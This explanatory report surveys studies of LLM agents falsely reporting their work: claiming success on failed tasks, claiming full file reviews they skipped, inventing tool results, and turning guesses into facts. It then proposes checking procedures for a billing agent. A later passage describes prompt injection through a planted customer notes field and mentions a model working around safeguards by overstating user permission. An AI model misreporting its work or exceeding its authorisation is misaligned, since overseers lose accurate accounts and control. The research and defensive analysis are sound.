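An agent may assume that an action worked. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. On the airline and retail tasks, the closing message claimed success in nearly half of the failed runs. Most runs succeeded, so false claims appeared in about 6% of all the conversations. The share of failed runs with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason in writing that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, the share was 75.8%, but that figure comes from older models such as GPT-4o and excludes agent designs that report success every time.

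Language models that control robots make the same mistake. In *From Language to Action* (2026), every model that failed at a task counted some of its failed trials as successes.

An agent may also claim to have done work it never did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files small enough to fit in their context, then checked which files each agent had read. Although a file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its final report or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

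Such a report can mislead another agent as easily as it can mislead a person. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, quoted by Smyth and colleagues, the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

Language-model agents sometimes invent tool results. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. In 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, the agent reported tool results although no tool had run. This happened largely because the program around the model let it write a tool call and a final answer in one go, then accepted the answer without running the call. An engineer can prevent this by cutting off the model's output after each tool call.

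Newer models make things up less often. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview avoided fabrication on 84.8% of prompts that call for a capability the model lacks, compared with 26.0% for the older Opus 4.6. Earlier models often wrote out fake tool calls and fake results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a further decline in invented inputs and false claims of completion, though its executive summary gives no rates.

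A tool can also run and return something useless. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values such as account balances and gave it a faulty result every time. They counted an answer as dishonest if it asserted a value the result could not support or gave a false reason for withholding one. No answers were dishonest when the result had an error status, but 18.6% were when it had an "ok" status and an outdated or unavailable value. The rate was highest, at 45.3%, when the word "REDACTED" replaced the value.

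Those readings were already stale when the tool returned them. A reading can also go stale later, while it is in the agent's history, for example when a customer changes address after the agent has copied the account details. None of these studies measures how often agents act on such a reading.

Finally, an agent can record a guess as fact when it summarizes its history. For example, "account 12 probably copied" may become "accounts 1 to 12 copied". *Improving LLM Agent Planning with In-Context Learning via Atomic Fact Augmentation* (Holt, Luyten and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that extracts short factual statements after each episode and uses them to propose actions, predict results and estimate values. One false statement could therefore distort all three.

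*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) reports that in 886 internal sessions reviewed by Anthropic, Mythos 5 sometimes presented guesses as facts and skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites the same system card for rates of dishonest code summaries, which were 4.6% for the new model and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. No one seems to have published how often an agent restates its guesses as facts when it summarises its own history.

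### Imagined changes in a plan

*Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026, revised October) begins with a case much like the delivery robot's, in which an agent assumes a door has opened without checking. The test tasks are graphs whose nodes represent things like subtasks or tool calls, each with a status such as pending, completed or failed. At every step, the language model chooses an action and predicts the new statuses. The *hallucinated-state rate* is the share of predicted statuses that are wrong.

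Hybrid-WM pairs the language model with a network of fewer than 100,000 parameters, trained on true transitions. For the most valuable and the riskiest actions, the network predicts the next state and the chance that each action is valid. The language model reads these predictions before it chooses an action.

A program then compares the nodes that the language model and the network each predict will change. The agreement score is the number of nodes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the language model predicts that nodes 3 and 7 will be completed and the network predicts that only node 3 will change, the score is 1/2. If the score is low, the program points out the discrepancy, for example that node 7 still depends on unfinished work, and requests a revision. A middling score raises the action's estimated risk.

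The score ignores what the nodes change to. If the language model predicts that node 3 will be completed and the network predicts that it will fail, the score is still a perfect 1 because both predictions change the node's status. An engineer who adopts the method should compare the statuses too, because the score misses this kind of error when the language model wrongly assumes success.

The table shows averages over four benchmarks, which cover workflows, chains of tool calls, resource allocation and system repair. Tokens are the units of text a language model reads and writes.

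| Method | Success | Success on long tasks | Hallucinated-state rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, direct | 49.6% | 26.5% | 25.2% | 9,961 |
| Language model, replanning | 66.8% | 47.1% | 20.5% | 16,389 |
| Network alone, with tree search | 62.5% | 55.9% | 6.0% | 262 |
| Hybrid-WM | 83.8% | 75.8% | 7.9% | 15,021 |

To save money, Song and Cai produced these figures with a program that imitates a language model instead of running a real one. They fitted its error rates to five real episodes of GPT-4o-mini on the workflow tasks, then scaled them for the other benchmarks. On those five episodes, the program overstated token use by a factor of three to four.

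In live runs with GPT-4o-mini on the four benchmarks, Hybrid-WM lowered the hallucinated-state rate from 17.6% to 3.5% and used 20% more tokens, but the agent completed every task with or without it. In another live test, where the agent followed links through a database of facts, the success rate rose from 83.3% to 87.2% and token use rose by 75%. So there is good evidence that the network makes predictions more accurate, but much less evidence that it helps agents finish their tasks.

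The evidence that false states persist is also weak. In the simulation, the replanning agent's chance of a false prediction or invalid action rose from 24.0% at the first step to 39.3% at the tenth. With Hybrid-WM, it rose from 11.9% to 16.4%. However, the agent received the true state at the start of every step, so an old prediction had little chance to carry over. The rise may also reflect how Song and Cai fitted the simulated error rates.

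### A fixed plan or a revised one

An agent can write its whole plan at the start and carry it out, or reconsider after each tool result. Reconsidering became common with ReAct (Yao et al., 2022), in which a language model repeatedly writes out its reasoning, takes an action and observes the result.

In Song and Cai's simulation, replanning raised success by 17 percentage points overall and 21 on long tasks, but used 65% more tokens per success. The comparison is imperfect even as a simulation, because they do not say that the direct agent writes its plan only once. Ni and colleagues' *Diplomacy* experiment addresses the question more directly. Their agent also did much better when it planned on the real board than when it replayed orders planned in simulation. Recent studies that run the same language model with and without replanning on the same software tasks, and report both success and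 cost, are hard to find.

A compromise is to keep the plan, compare each result with the predicted one, and rewrite the plan only when they differ. The simulation gives this some support. Selective correction had a success rate of 83.8%, while correction at every step had a success rate of 82.3% and used 17% more tokens per success.

### A checking procedure

For the billing agent, the procedure would look like this:

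1. Label each entry in the record as a prediction, an observation or somebody else's report, and store observations with their source and time. "Account 12 copied" becomes "the copy command for account 12 returned OK at 10:42; new record not yet read".
2. Before acting, test the action's preconditions in the real system. The account should exist in the old system and be absent from the new one.
3. After each change, read back the record that should have changed, using a different call from the one that changed it. Compare the customer number and balance with the original.
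4. Just before an irreversible step, re-read everything it depends on. Before the deletion, that means all 40 new accounts and the user's instruction to delete the old ones.
5. When the history gets too long, rebuild the summary from the live system and the original tool results, never from the previous summary. Anything the agent has not confirmed keeps its label.

The best direct evidence supports labelling failed lookups. Sethi and colleagues added an instruction that made the model write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before each answer. Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. An instruction to check the result that gave no label for failure lowered the rate only to 6.54%. The status line also worked with the prompts of three existing agent frameworks, though less completely. With CrewAI's prompt, the rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1%.

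Every lookup in that experiment failed, so it does not show whether the instruction makes a model reject good results. The experiment also did not test labels on predictions over a long run. A program can also catch bad results before the model reads them by turning an outdated or blank value into an explicit error. Sethi and colleagues propose this as future work, and they found that the model reported explicit errors honestly, which suggests it would help.

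The evidence for testing preconditions is weaker. In Song and Cai's simulation, estimating whether each action was valid cut invalid actions from 17.0% to 8.7% but raised success by only about one point. Chen and Chen found that asking a language model to check preconditions for itself made little difference, so the agent should test them against the real system.

The evidence that reading back results helps is indirect. In the telecom tasks that Advani studied, the simulated customer could check the outcome independently, and only 3% of failures were false successes. But this was the only such set of tasks, and it may have differed from the others in other ways. Serval's reminders of the correct count kept the model on track, which is more controlled evidence, but a program supplied them, so the agent didn't have to look.

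Asking another language model to read the transcript is a poor substitute for checking the database. Advani tried five such judges with several prompts, and none scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is chance. When each method could flag a tenth of the runs for human review, a simple classifier based on word patterns caught 72% of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, so it can help reviewers choose which runs to check but can't replace checking the database.

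None of these studies directly tests re-reading before irreversible steps or rebuilding a summary from sources. The argument for re-reading is that it takes little time compared with the harm it may prevent. Pakhomov and colleagues report a result related to rebuilding summaries, in which agents did worse when the transcript had been corrected but the world had not. A rebuilt summary should also keep the working values the agent still needs, since dropping them can stop it from finishing. It should keep past observations too, because they accounted for much of the benefit of simulation in ALFWorld.

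### What checking saves and costs

Suppose each step of a 40-step task has a 2% chance of failing silently, that is, without an error message. The chance that all 40 steps succeed is 0.98⁴⁰, or 45%, so an unchecked run has a 55% chance of containing at least one error. For a block of ten steps, the chance is 18%. Checking after every ten steps keeps the agent from building more than nine further steps on the first error, though it doesn't make that error less likely.

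The next table assumes that a check always reveals a failure somewhere in the block, and that the agent then undoes the block and repeats it. The last two columns give the expected total effort, measured in steps.

| Steps between checks | Expected steps carried out | Expected checks | Total if a check takes as long as a step | Total if a check takes a tenth as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 41 | 82 | 45 |
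| 5 | 44 | 9 | 53 | 45 |
| 10 | 49 | 5 | 54 | 49 |
| 40 | 90 | 2 | 92 | 90 |

Even a check that takes as long as a step is worth making every five or ten steps. If a check takes a tenth as long as a step, the agent may as well check after every step. The trade-off resembles the interval formula for robots, with repeated work in place of drift. If a failure can't be undone, the table doesn't apply and the agent has to check before taking the step.

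Some checks in the procedure take many more tokens and tool calls than others. A status line takes a few tokens. Testing a precondition or reading back a result usually takes one more tool call, plus the tokens to read its output. Rereading all 40 accounts before the deletion takes at least 40 reads unless the system can return them together, and rebuilding a summary may require rereading most of the original results.

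The 55% figure assumes that a failure at one step does not change the chance of failure at another, but real failures often share a cause. If an expired login made every step fail in one run out of 50, and there were no other failures, the average rate would still be 2% per step, but only 2% of runs would contain an error. If no run contained more than one failure, the same average would put an error in 80% of runs. Errors that lead to more errors, as in self-conditioning, increase the damage after the first failure but do not change the chance of a first failure, provided that 2% is the rate while the record is still correct.

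Checks also miss some failures. If each step has a 2% chance of failing, a check that misses a tenth of failures leaves a 0.2% chance of an undetected failure per step, or about an 8% chance of at least one over 40 steps.

### When the observation itself is false

A correct tool result can mislead an agent if the call contained the wrong argument. Gurram changed one argument in an agent's first tool call, so that it requested the weather for Manchester instead of London, for example. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The starting rate was high partly because the prompt did not include the tools' parameter formats. Repeating the altered call would not reveal the error, because it would return the weather for Manchester again. A read-back should therefore confirm that the result is for the right city or account before comparing any values.

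Someone may also have planted the observation. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker puts text where an agent will read it, such as a web page or a customer's notes field, hoping the agent will obey it. If an attacker writes in the notes on account 7 that somebody has verified the copy and approved the deletion, the agent will find the same claim every time it re-reads the notes.

Re-reading a source therefore helps only when the agent has reason to trust it, which depends mainly on who can write to it. Customers can fill in a notes field, but they should not be able to edit the new system's account table. The billing agent should query that table through its own login and treat notes, emails and other agents' reports as claims to check. It should also check the time of each reading, because two readings from the same outdated copy are no better than one.

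OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to injected instructions than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark. This robustness does little against planted facts, such as a false balance, because they contain no instruction for the model to refuse.

Agents can also be wrong about what they have permission to do. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Anthropic's internal monitoring also caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safeguards, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. Before deleting the old accounts, the billing agent should find the approval in the user's own messages or in a system that neither it nor a customer can edit. If it finds no approval there, it should ask a person or archive the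 accounts for a month instead.
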